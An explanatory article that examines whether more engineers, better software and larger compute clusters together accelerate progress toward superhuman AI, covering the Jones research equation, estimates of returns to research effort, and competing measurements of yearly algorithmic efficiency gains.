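# Do More Engineers, Better Software and Larger Networks Speed Progress Toward Superhuman Machine Intelligence?

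## What is the argument that engineers, software and networks together speed up AI?

Superhuman machine intelligence means a machine that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Forecasts of when someone will build one go back at least to the early 1960s, and many are based on the inputs to AI research. One long-standing argument is based on three inputs: the world has more trained engineers every year, software keeps improving, and engineers can network more computers to work on a single problem. According to this argument, the machine will arrive sooner than people would expect from looking at only one input, because all three grow together.

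Superhuman machine intelligence has had several names. The statistician I. J. Good called it an "ultraintelligent machine". The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers "superintelligence", which he defines in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. These standards are not equally high. A machine could beat every engineer at engineering and still fall short of Bostrom's definition, so people using different definitions can agree about every trend and still predict different arrival dates.

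### Training compute, software progress and effective compute

To train a model, a developer runs data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) approximates a language model's training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

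Software progress happens when better algorithms, data or training methods reduce the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. If a new method gets the same test score with half the compute, the software is twice as good.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. Suppose that two years after training the model above, the developer can match it with only 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a quarter of the original amount, so the efficiency gain is 4. If the developer also has ten times as much hardware time and uses 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train the next model, that model's effective compute is 4 × 1.2 × 10²³, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. This is 40 times the first model's effective compute, and it is the amount of training compute the developer would have needed to get the same result with the old software.

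The concept is a simplification, as the people who use it mostly admit. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists several problems. Software may improve more at some scales of training than at others, which a single multiplier cannot capture. Software may also improve more at reproducing existing capabilities with less compute than at producing new ones. This second problem matters a lot for forecasts of superhuman machines, because nobody has built one yet, and efficiency gains measured on existing capabilities may not carry over to superhuman ones.

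### The premises, and what would count against them

Laid out step by step, the argument looks like this:

1. The number of engineers, the quality of software and the amount of networked computing are all growing.
2. An increase in any one of them makes AI systems more capable, even if the other two stay the same.
3. The inputs multiply one another's effect, rather than merely adding to it.
4. So AI reaches the superhuman level sooner than any single trend suggests.

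A made-up example shows why it matters that gains in training compute and software efficiency multiply. Suppose a superhuman machine needs about 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model, or roughly ten doublings, though nobody knows the real figure. If training compute doubles every year and software doesn't improve, reaching that level takes about ten years. If software efficiency also doubles every year, effective compute quadruples annually and it takes about five years.

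The claim that the inputs are growing is the easiest part of the argument to check. Evidence against it would include a flat or falling headcount, an end to the fall in the compute needed for a fixed test score, or a limit on how many chips engineers can use in one training run. Headcount can also grow without speeding progress much if too few people work on the right problems. More people were working in AI by 1985, but the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff complained that the commercial success of expert systems (programs built from many hand-entered facts about one field) was drawing bright graduate students away from general theory, which he saw as the bottleneck.

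It is harder to establish whether each input raises capability, because in practice they all change at once. The best evidence would come from changing one input while holding the others fixed. If a laboratory doubled its staff, kept the same computers and got no better results, that would count against the premise that more engineers raise capability. For networks, extra processors don't speed up the training calculations that have to happen one after another. *GATE* notes that developers usually design deep learning models to run mostly in parallel, but some serial work remains. There is no consensus on the value of extra research labour. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill report that experts "disagree wildly" about how much AI progress would accelerate if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, worked on it.

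The most doubtful premise is that the inputs multiply. Effective compute is defined as a product, so the formula is not evidence that the inputs multiply in practice. An early application shows how much an estimate can depend on this assumption. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) combined a 300,000-fold rise in the compute used by the largest training runs with a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over the same years. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase. But the 25-fold gain came from image classification, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear how well this represents AI as a whole.

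A software gain that changes with the size of the training run would be evidence against the claim that software and compute multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports such a gain. Most of the innovations tested gave the same small benefit at every scale. Together they gave less than a tenfold improvement and accounted for only about a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Much of the rest depended on growing compute. If so, software and compute are not independent multipliers, and a forecaster who projects past software gains into a future where compute has stalled will overestimate progress.

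Multiplying software by compute and then by the number of engineers would count the engineers' work twice, because engineers write the better software and build the larger networks. It makes more sense to treat the number of engineers as affecting how fast software and compute grow.

The conclusion holds only against forecasters who track a single input. A forecast extrapolated from test scores already includes the combined effect of engineers, software and networks. Their growth is therefore no reason to change the forecast, unless one of them is about to grow faster or slower than before.

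### Where the argument comes from

Each of the best-known early texts contains some parts of the argument, often used for a different purpose, but none contains all three.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) makes a similar argument about software. Good wrote that better computers and better programming techniques were greatly accelerating AI work, "especially the latter", because researchers could now change a program in minutes rather than weeks. The essay also describes a network, but one that would form only once intelligent machines exist. These machines could link up and act as one, which would give them an advantage over human committees, whose members have to communicate through slow speech. In a note, Good added that a large enough brain might instead have problems of organisation it could not overcome, much as a company can grow too large. Good guessed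 that all this would happen in 1978.

The better-known text, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that the first such machine would be built in the twentieth century. He expected it to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once and perhaps connected by tiny radios. The essay doesn't address whether a growing number of engineers would get us to that machine sooner, because the acceleration it describes begins only after the machine is built.

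The case from headcount is in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, and it comes with equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines that do the same work, with the human community set at 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then:

dc/dt = R·x  and  d(ln x)/dt = A·c

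In the left-hand equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy machine researchers. In the right-hand equation, the percentage rate at which computing improves is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose A (about 0.173) so that a community of size 1 doubles the computing power per dollar every four years. A community of size 2 would double it every two years.

The result of each equation feeds into the other, so for any positive R the community becomes infinitely large after a finite time. At R = 0.1 this takes about 11 years; with a tenth of that spending, it takes more than 21. Solomonoff did not believe the community would become infinite, because such results usually mean that the equations are breaking down. His equations also depend on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies. He claimed only a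 growth factor of at least 100 in those 11 years.

In this model, the number of human researchers stays constant. Humans alone produce steady improvement, and all of the acceleration comes from adding machines. Doubling the number of human researchers would double the pace, but only because the right-hand equation assumes so, and Solomonoff offered no data to support that assumption. In an afterthought to the essay, he wrote that two scientists working independently have about twice the productivity of one, but two who communicate very well have far more, so the parts of one large machine should do better still. This is probably the clearest early statement that researchers or machines achieve more when connected than when working separately, but it is also a conjecture.

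*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gives networks their most prominent role. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology. He presented these as alternatives and did not multiply them together. His network was the Internet with people on it, and he thought it might reach superhuman intelligence first. The modern argument is instead about thousands of chips wired together to train one model.

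Vinge based the timing mainly on the steady improvement of hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected software to cause delay. Writing it would be "a tricky process", so intelligent machines would probably come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He also wrote that if the event were not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware.

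The phrase "superhuman machine intelligence" appears in two 2015 blog posts by Sam Altman, who went on to co-found OpenAI. *Machine intelligence, part 1* describes progress as "a double exponential function" in which human-written programs and computing power improve exponentially, and self-improving software will too. *Machine intelligence, part 2* suggests that readers who want to guess a date think about computational power and algorithmic development. Engineers come up only when Altman argues that regulation would not make US companies lose their lead, given their "density of talent", which concerns where the machine gets built rather than when. Neither post names networks of computers as a driver of progress.

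A closer precursor to the combined argument is *Intelligence explosion analysis draft*, a rough text on the forum LessWrong. It lists better algorithms and a growing number of researchers at well-funded universities among the things that could speed up machine intelligence. More recent versions rely on machine labour instead. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, for instance, describes a scenario in which a leading laboratory replaces a few hundred researchers with more than 100,000 times as many automated ones.

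### Growing inputs, continued progress and accelerating progress

Altman's term "double exponential" conflates separate claims. If programs and computing power each improve exponentially, their product also grows exponentially, faster than either but still with a constant doubling time. For example, if each doubles every year, their product doubles every six months. In a true double exponential, the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Self-improving software might cause that, but exponential improvement in programs and computers alone does not.

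The argument involves three claims that need different evidence. The first is that inputs are growing, which counting engineers or chips can settle. The second is that capability keeps rising. The third and strongest is that progress accelerates, meaning that each doubling of effective compute takes less time than the one before, or that capability rises by more each year on a fixed scale. Growing inputs do not guarantee acceleration. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a field may need more and more researchers just to keep its pace, so progress can stay steady or even slow while inputs grow quickly.

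The usual way of measuring software progress makes the confusion worse. Ho and colleagues represent software progress as a multiplier on a model's parameters and data, and they assume the multiplier grows by the same percentage every year. This gives a reasonable average rate, but it cannot show whether progress has sped up. That would require comparing separate estimates of the rate for earlier and later years.

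Forecasts of a shorter wait are also weak evidence of acceleration. In 2015 Altman said superhuman machine intelligence was "probably still decades away". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, reported that by September 2024 he thought it could be a few thousand days away. Three thousand days is a little over eight years, which points to the early 2030s. Decades from 2015 means 2035 or later. Most of the apparent change comes from the nine years that passed between the two forecasts.

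## How can growth in inputs be turned into a rate of progress?

Even with a perfect count of engineers and chips, a forecaster would need an equation to turn growth in those inputs into a rate of progress. Economists who study research mostly use one from Charles Jones, who pointed out in 1995 that US economic growth had stayed roughly steady while the number of researchers rose enormously. Forecasters now apply the same equation to software.

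### The equation

Let A be software efficiency. (Solomonoff used the same letter for a constant.) Let R be research effort, which combines people, AI systems doing research work, and experiment compute. The equation, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the Jones law of motion, is then:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

The growth rate is expressed as a fraction of the current level, like an interest rate. θ is a constant that makes the units consistent, and the two exponents are the more interesting parameters.

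λ captures the parallelisation penalty. Two researchers working at the same time may try the same idea, or one may have to wait for the other's result. If λ is 1, there is no penalty and twice the effort gives twice the speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests 0.75 as a conservative value, at which 100 times the effort makes research only about 30 times faster.

β captures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time efficiency doubles, the same effort produces growth that is slower by a factor of 2^β. If β is 1, for instance, growth halves. If β is 0, nothing gets harder, and a fixed workforce can improve software by the same percentage every year forever. Solomonoff's equation for computing hardware was this special case, with λ at 1 and β at 0, which is why a community twice as large doubled the pace for good.

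### Steady growth in effort gives steady progress

Suppose effort grows at a constant rate g_R. For efficiency to grow at a constant rate g_A as well, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay the same from year to year. R^λ grows at the rate λ·g_R, while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β·g_A. These cancel only if:

λ·g_R = β·g_A, which means g_A = (λ/β)·g_R

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

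As long as β is above zero, efficiency growth moves toward this steady state from either side. If efficiency grows faster than r·g_R, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the workforce expands, and progress slows. If efficiency grows more slowly, the expanding workforce more than offsets the rising difficulty, and progress speeds up.

In this model, a workforce that grows by the same percentage every year sustains steady progress but does not accelerate it. For progress to keep accelerating, the workforce's growth rate must keep rising. Hiring still helps the field reach any given level of efficiency sooner, since progress would slow without new researchers.

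### A worked example

Suppose research effort doubles every year and software efficiency triples. Their growth rates are the natural logarithms of these yearly factors, so r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.58.

If hiring slows and effort grows only 1.41-fold a year, effort doubles every two years instead of every year, which is half the previous growth rate. Efficiency growth eventually halves too, settling at 1.41^1.58, or about 1.73-fold a year. If λ is 1, efficiency is still growing about 1.87-fold a year four years after the slowdown, so a forecaster relying on recent progress would be too optimistic for a while.

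If effort stops growing, progress continues but slows each year. With λ at 1, efficiency grows about 2.3-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second, 1.3-fold in the fifth and 1.16-fold in the tenth. The total gain over the decade is about 27-fold, compared with 59,000-fold if effort had kept doubling.

These transitions depend on λ and β separately, not just on their ratio. With λ at 0.5 and the same r, the gain over the decade would be about 115-fold, because the difficulty of finding ideas would rise more slowly. A forecaster can use r to predict the rate at which progress will settle, but not how long it will take to get there.

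If the workforce doubles overnight and then goes back to doubling every year, progress speeds up only temporarily. Efficiency growth gradually returns to threefold a year, and software ends up three times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, which is a head start of one year.

### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known test of whether β is above zero. Many growth models assume that a constant number of researchers can produce constant exponential growth. To check this, the paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the number of researchers working on it. If the assumption is right, this ratio should stay flat.

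In most cases they couldn't count researchers directly, so they divided research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This method has the advantage of giving less weight to lower-paid (and presumably less talented) researchers. That weighting is one reason they set λ to 1 in their main analysis and tried 3/4 only as a check.

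Their clearest case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, about 35% a year, stayed steady from 1971 to 2014, while research effort at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year. If β had been zero, 18 times the effort should have made chip density grow 18 times as fast.

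Semiconductors had the mildest diminishing returns of the cases with a declining trend for which Bloom and colleagues estimated β, even though their research productivity fell quickly. Dividing the 7% yearly fall in research productivity by the 35% growth in density gave a β of 0.2. If λ is 1, r is then about 5. For the US economy, β was 3.4, so r was only about 0.3. Productivity fell quickly in semiconductors mainly because firms put in so much effort and made so much progress.

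They found that research productivity fell almost everywhere else they looked, including in crop yields, medical research and more than 85% of the firms in their sample. But it rose on one of their two measures for cotton, and in cancer research it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling steeply.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the study, objects to the word "harder" and calls it "rather odd" to treat exponential growth as the normal case. A doubling today adds millions of times as many transistors as one in the early 1970s did, so it shouldn't be surprising that it takes more people. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, and write that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For AI forecasts this is mostly a question of wording. If reaching a superhuman machine takes some number of doublings of effective compute,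 the effort per doubling is the right thing to measure.

### Estimates for machine learning

The same equation gives much higher returns for AI software than for the US economy, though the estimates are rough.

| Field | Measure of effort | Estimate of r | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 (90% interval 0.82 to 2.42) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 (90% interval 0.46 to 3.67) | Erdil and colleagues |
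| Computer chess | Tests run per day | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer chips | Research spending divided by wages | About 5, if λ is 1 | Bloom and colleagues |
| US economy | Research spending divided by wages | About 0.3, if λ is 1 | Bloom and colleagues |

The estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) rest on very little data. For each field, Erdil and colleagues started with an extremely broad range of possible values for r and narrowed it using a single average rate of improvement. In computer vision, that rate was a doubling of efficiency every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much less data a system needs to learn a task, which is a slightly different quantity.

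Chess has far better data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, so there is a daily record of effort and more than 250 measurements of efficiency. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 that Erdil and colleagues got by fitting the whole equation.

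The division is valid only in the steady state, and Stockfish seems to have been far from it. With r at 0.83, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, so this fit implies that its progress should slow down even if testing keeps growing at the same rate.

The chess result is a reason for caution about the most recent estimate for AI as a whole, which uses the same division. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that software efficiency triples each year. They measure growth in effort as a weighted average of the growth in its components, including staff and experiment compute, with weights based on how much laboratories spend on each. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the weights, but they hardly matter because staff and chips were both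 roughly tripling each year. Efficiency and effort then grow equally fast, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

Forecasting models have used similar values. *GATE* uses a default r of 1.25 for software, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32. Whether r is above or below 1 makes little difference while humans supply the effort, but becomes important if better software starts to supply it.

### How far to trust these numbers

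Much of the disagreement comes from how effort is defined. For Moore's law, Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions. When they used patents to estimate the share of each firm's research devoted to semiconductors, and counted only that share, research productivity fell 8-fold. When they applied the same measure to Intel and AMD alone, it fell 352-fold, because those companies started out tiny. With λ at 1, the first figure implies an r of about 7 and the second an r of less than 3. AI forecasters face the same problem. They could count the staff of a few leading laboratories or everyone who publishes on machine learning, and the first group can grow much faster.

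Omitting an input from the measure of effort can matter even more. The computer vision estimate counts only authors, but those authors also had more computing power for experiments every year. If that computing power produced some of the gains, the estimate overstates the authors' contribution. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts r at roughly 1 to 4 for AI software, but lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing.

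The measure of efficiency is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly software progress that range from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold. If progress were tenfold a year instead of threefold, and effort still tripled, their r would rise from 1 to about 2.1.

A more basic problem is that a time trend can look like a return to effort. In the worked example, effort doubles and efficiency triples each year, which gives an r of 1.58. But efficiency might have tripled every year no matter how many people worked on it, perhaps because of advances in other fields. The data would be the same, but the true effect of effort would be zero. When both series grow exponentially, collecting more data of this kind can't distinguish the two explanations.

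This problem also arises in practice. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy and found research effort and productivity so closely correlated (0.974) that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. It would be strange to conclude that research doesn't matter, but the belief that it does has to rest on something other than these data.

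Stockfish does better on this test because its efficiency did not simply follow the rises and falls in its testing. A λ of zero fits the Stockfish data significantly worse (p = 0.004). However, volunteers may run more tests when the program looks promising, in which case progress would also cause effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but did not find one.

Finally, r may change over time. Software on fixed hardware must eventually approach a physical limit, and Forethought notes that r would fall to zero there, though nobody knows how far away that limit is. Effort in AI may also have already departed from its past trend. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. They had no figures for how much laboratories spend on this, and assumed it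 was still a small part of the total. If effort has recently sped up, efficiency will lag behind it, and dividing the growth rates will underestimate r, the opposite of the error in chess.

λ could change as well. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that a constant λ lets progress go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers join in. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. On this view there is a ceiling on how much effort a field can use at once, and better tools for dividing up and coordinating work raise it. Past data would tell us little about such a ceiling if, as Trammell thinks, a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint.

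Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Comparing groups over the same period would show how much is lost to duplicated work and coordination, which λ measures, without confusing that loss with the effect of ideas getting harder to find as the field advances.

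## How fast is AI software improving?

Researchers can't observe software efficiency directly, so they infer it from how capable AI models are, how much compute went into training them and when they came out. Nearly all estimates for language models imply that the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls several-fold every year. Beyond that, the estimates disagree widely, which is partly why r is so uncertain.

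Cunningham and colleagues compare the usual way of measuring software progress to the way economists measure productivity. Economists work out how much of a country's growth extra labour and capital can explain, and count the rest as productivity growth. AI researchers likewise work out how much of the improvement in capability extra training compute can explain, and count the rest as software progress. That remainder also includes anything else that raised the scores, and any errors in the compute figures.

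### Following the cheapest model that reaches a fixed capability

The simpler method starts with a capability level, such as a score on a test. The researcher finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The researcher plots these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a line, whose slope gives the rate of progress. If the first model used 10²⁴ FLOP and a model released two years later used 10²², software efficiency rose 100-fold in two years, or tenfold a year.

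It's also possible to hold compute fixed and compare capabilities. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, gives an example in the essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The calculation goes like this:

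1. Plot the MMLU scores of other GPT models against their training compute, to see how much extra compute usually goes with a higher score.
2. Use that relationship to estimate how much compute it would have taken to reach gpt-oss-20b's score by scaling alone.
3. Divide this by the compute gpt-oss-20b actually took. The result is the total efficiency gain.
4. Convert the total into a yearly rate.

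AI software is improving by about 2× to 5× a year. Over five years, that compounds to between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, so even a single pair of models leaves a lot of room for disagreement. The estimate may be too low because the GPT models in step 1 had better software as they got larger, so the plot probably overstates the effect of compute. It may also be too high because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so some of its advantage comes from using more compute per question.

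Aaron Scher applied the fixed-capability method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher measured capability with an index that averages several benchmarks, and drew a line for each of a range of scores. The median line fell 16× a year. An average using weights that Scher chose by judgement fell about 60× a year. Scher forecast 20× for the next year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

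"Catch-up" in the title means how quickly developers can match an existing capability with few resources. It is probably faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the goal is achievable and can train their models on the leader's outputs. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a large difference of this kind among 809 language models. Higher training compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best ones. Software mattered much more for smaller models. After January 2023, the major developers cut the compute needed for a fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by a factor of 50.

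### Fitting a statistical model

The other method includes all the models at once, not just those that used the least compute. The researcher writes an equation that links capability, compute and date, then finds the parameter values that best fit the data.

The best-known estimate comes from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They measured capability by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With the symbols slightly changed, their equation is:

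loss = c₀ + c₁/(p·N)^m + c₂/(q·D)^n

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. The exponents m and n determine how quickly loss falls as N and D grow, and no model's loss can fall below c₀. The factors p and q represent software progress and grow by a fixed percentage every year. If q doubles, a model can reach the same loss with half as much data.

The study covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, or roughly 3× a year. Epoch AI's summary gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, but the published abstract gives a much wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. The estimate is now mostly of historical interest because the data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

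Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used more recent models and a broader measure of capability. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so they combined 38 of them into one capability score, C, for 179 models. They then assumed that:

C = k·ln F + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is software quality. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability, C, with e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

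Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in software. Meta had released three suitable families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, each with several sizes of model trained in the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The central estimate is therefore that software improves by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, a year.

This result depends heavily on k. With a lower k, compute explains less of the improvement and software explains more. LLaMA 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. The estimate of k is based on only 12 models, four from each family.

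Using more models does not solve the problem. Estimating k from every model with known compute, ignoring release dates, gives 2.7× a year, while fitting compute and date together gives 20×. Developers used more compute and better software at the same time, so the data can't show how much each contributed. The fixed-capability method, used as a check, gives rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×.

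In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used another measure of capability, the time horizon developed by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, they found that the time horizon rose fairly regularly with training compute when the software stayed the same. They combined this relationship with a model of how research produces better software, and estimated that software improves about 3.5× a year. Their model makes the convenient but debatable assumption that experiment compute is the only input to software research.

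### Training efficiency and inference efficiency

All of these figures concern the compute needed to train a model. Inference efficiency concerns the compute needed to run it afterwards. Developers can reduce one by increasing the other. Training a small model on far more data than usual takes more compute than necessary, but the model then needs little compute to run. Reasoning models do the reverse, using more compute on each question to get better answers from the same training. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold through this trade-off takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

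Training efficiency affects how soon someone can build a superhuman machine. Once one exists, inference efficiency affects how many copies a given number of chips can run, and so how much research the copies could do.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated inference efficiency from prices between April 2024 and October 2025. It used the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token, because newer models often generate many more tokens for each answer. Among models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a competition mathematics benchmark.

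Prices can also fall because of competition or cheaper chips. A separate estimate for open-weight models reduces the effect of competition, because anyone can download and run these models, so sellers can't charge much more than the computing costs. The price of a fixed GPQA score from these models fell 4.6× a year. Hardware costs fell about 30% a year, which leaves 4.6 × 0.7, or about 3.2× a year, for software, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

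The two figures of about 3×, one for training and one for inference, don't confirm each other because they measure different things over different years. The inference figure also depends heavily on which models are included. With all open-weight models, not just the best-value ones, the estimate for GPQA falls to 0.85×, which would mean no progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimising for other goals, such as speed, rather than for a good benchmark score at low cost.

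### Estimates from 2026

After reviewing the evidence in February 2026, Anson Ho guessed that software was improving about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The estimate covers all of training, including post-training, the later stages when developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason. Ho reached it by judgement rather than calculation, and wrote that it might change from day to day.

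The figures published since July 2026 mostly recombine older ones. Tadepalli, writing in October, averaged four growth rates, again expressed as natural logarithms:

- 1.17 for inference, from Gundlach and colleagues
- 0.99 for pre-training, from the 2024 study
- 0.92 for image classification
- 0.09 for language-model improvements that work equally well at any scale of training

Tadepalli was interested in how much research AI systems could do, so gave inference half the weight and split the rest equally among the other three. The average is 0.92, or about 2.5× a year, and Tadepalli used a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. The average depends on the choice of weights, and Tadepalli acknowledges that none of the four is quite the intended quantity.

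*The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on AI governance, gives a range of 3× to 60× a year, based on the 2024 study and on work by Scher and Anson Ho. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), from February, gives a range of 2× to 6×, citing only the 2024 study. The measurements behind all these figures end in 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether software progress changed in 2026.

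| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90%) |
| MIRI (Scher) | Training, catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× (80%, around a forecast of 20×) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training, mostly pre-training | 6× | 1× to 50× (across model families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training, mostly pre-training | 3.5× | 2× to 40× (95%, as Anson Ho reports it) |
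| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference, 2024–2025 | 3× | 1.5× to 6.8× (90%, for GPQA) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All training, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Average of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

### Why the estimates disagree

One reason is a shortage of data. The estimate requires each model's release date, capability score and training compute, and developers often keep the compute figure secret. With only a few models on each line, one unusual model can change the slope enormously. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two were similarly capable, but GPT-5 took about a fifth of the compute. xAI probably used an unusually large amount of compute for Grok 4. Software is unlikely to have improved fivefold in a month, since at that rate it would improve about 240 million-fold in a year.

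One of Scher's capability levels has a similar problem and gives a rate of 30,000× a year. An outlier this high raises an average much more than a median, which helps explain why Scher got both 60× and 16× from the same data.

Tracking the model that reaches a given score with the least compute can also exaggerate progress, because that model is often exceptional in some way. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the improvement shared by all developers was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. But the compute needed for the low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold with small developers included.

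### Whitfill's criticism

The statistical models have a different weakness. The 2024 study assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) objects that software quality differs between laboratories, and that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

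This can bias the result in either direction. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the model will attribute improvements from better algorithms to data, and so underestimate software progress. But a laboratory with better algorithms might need less data to beat its rivals. If so, data will look less useful than it is, and the model will overestimate software progress.

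Whitfill found some evidence that the 2024 study overestimated progress in using data. The study's estimate of this progress is a yearly improvement divided by an exponent n, which describes how much extra data helps. The study's value for n was about 0.04, but n is about 0.37 in experiments that vary the data while keeping the algorithms fixed. If the study's n is nine times too low, its growth rate is nine times too high.

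If the correction by a factor of nine applied to the whole estimate of 3× a year, software would be improving only about 13% a year, and the compute needed for a given loss would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this factor a first pass, since the two values of n could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

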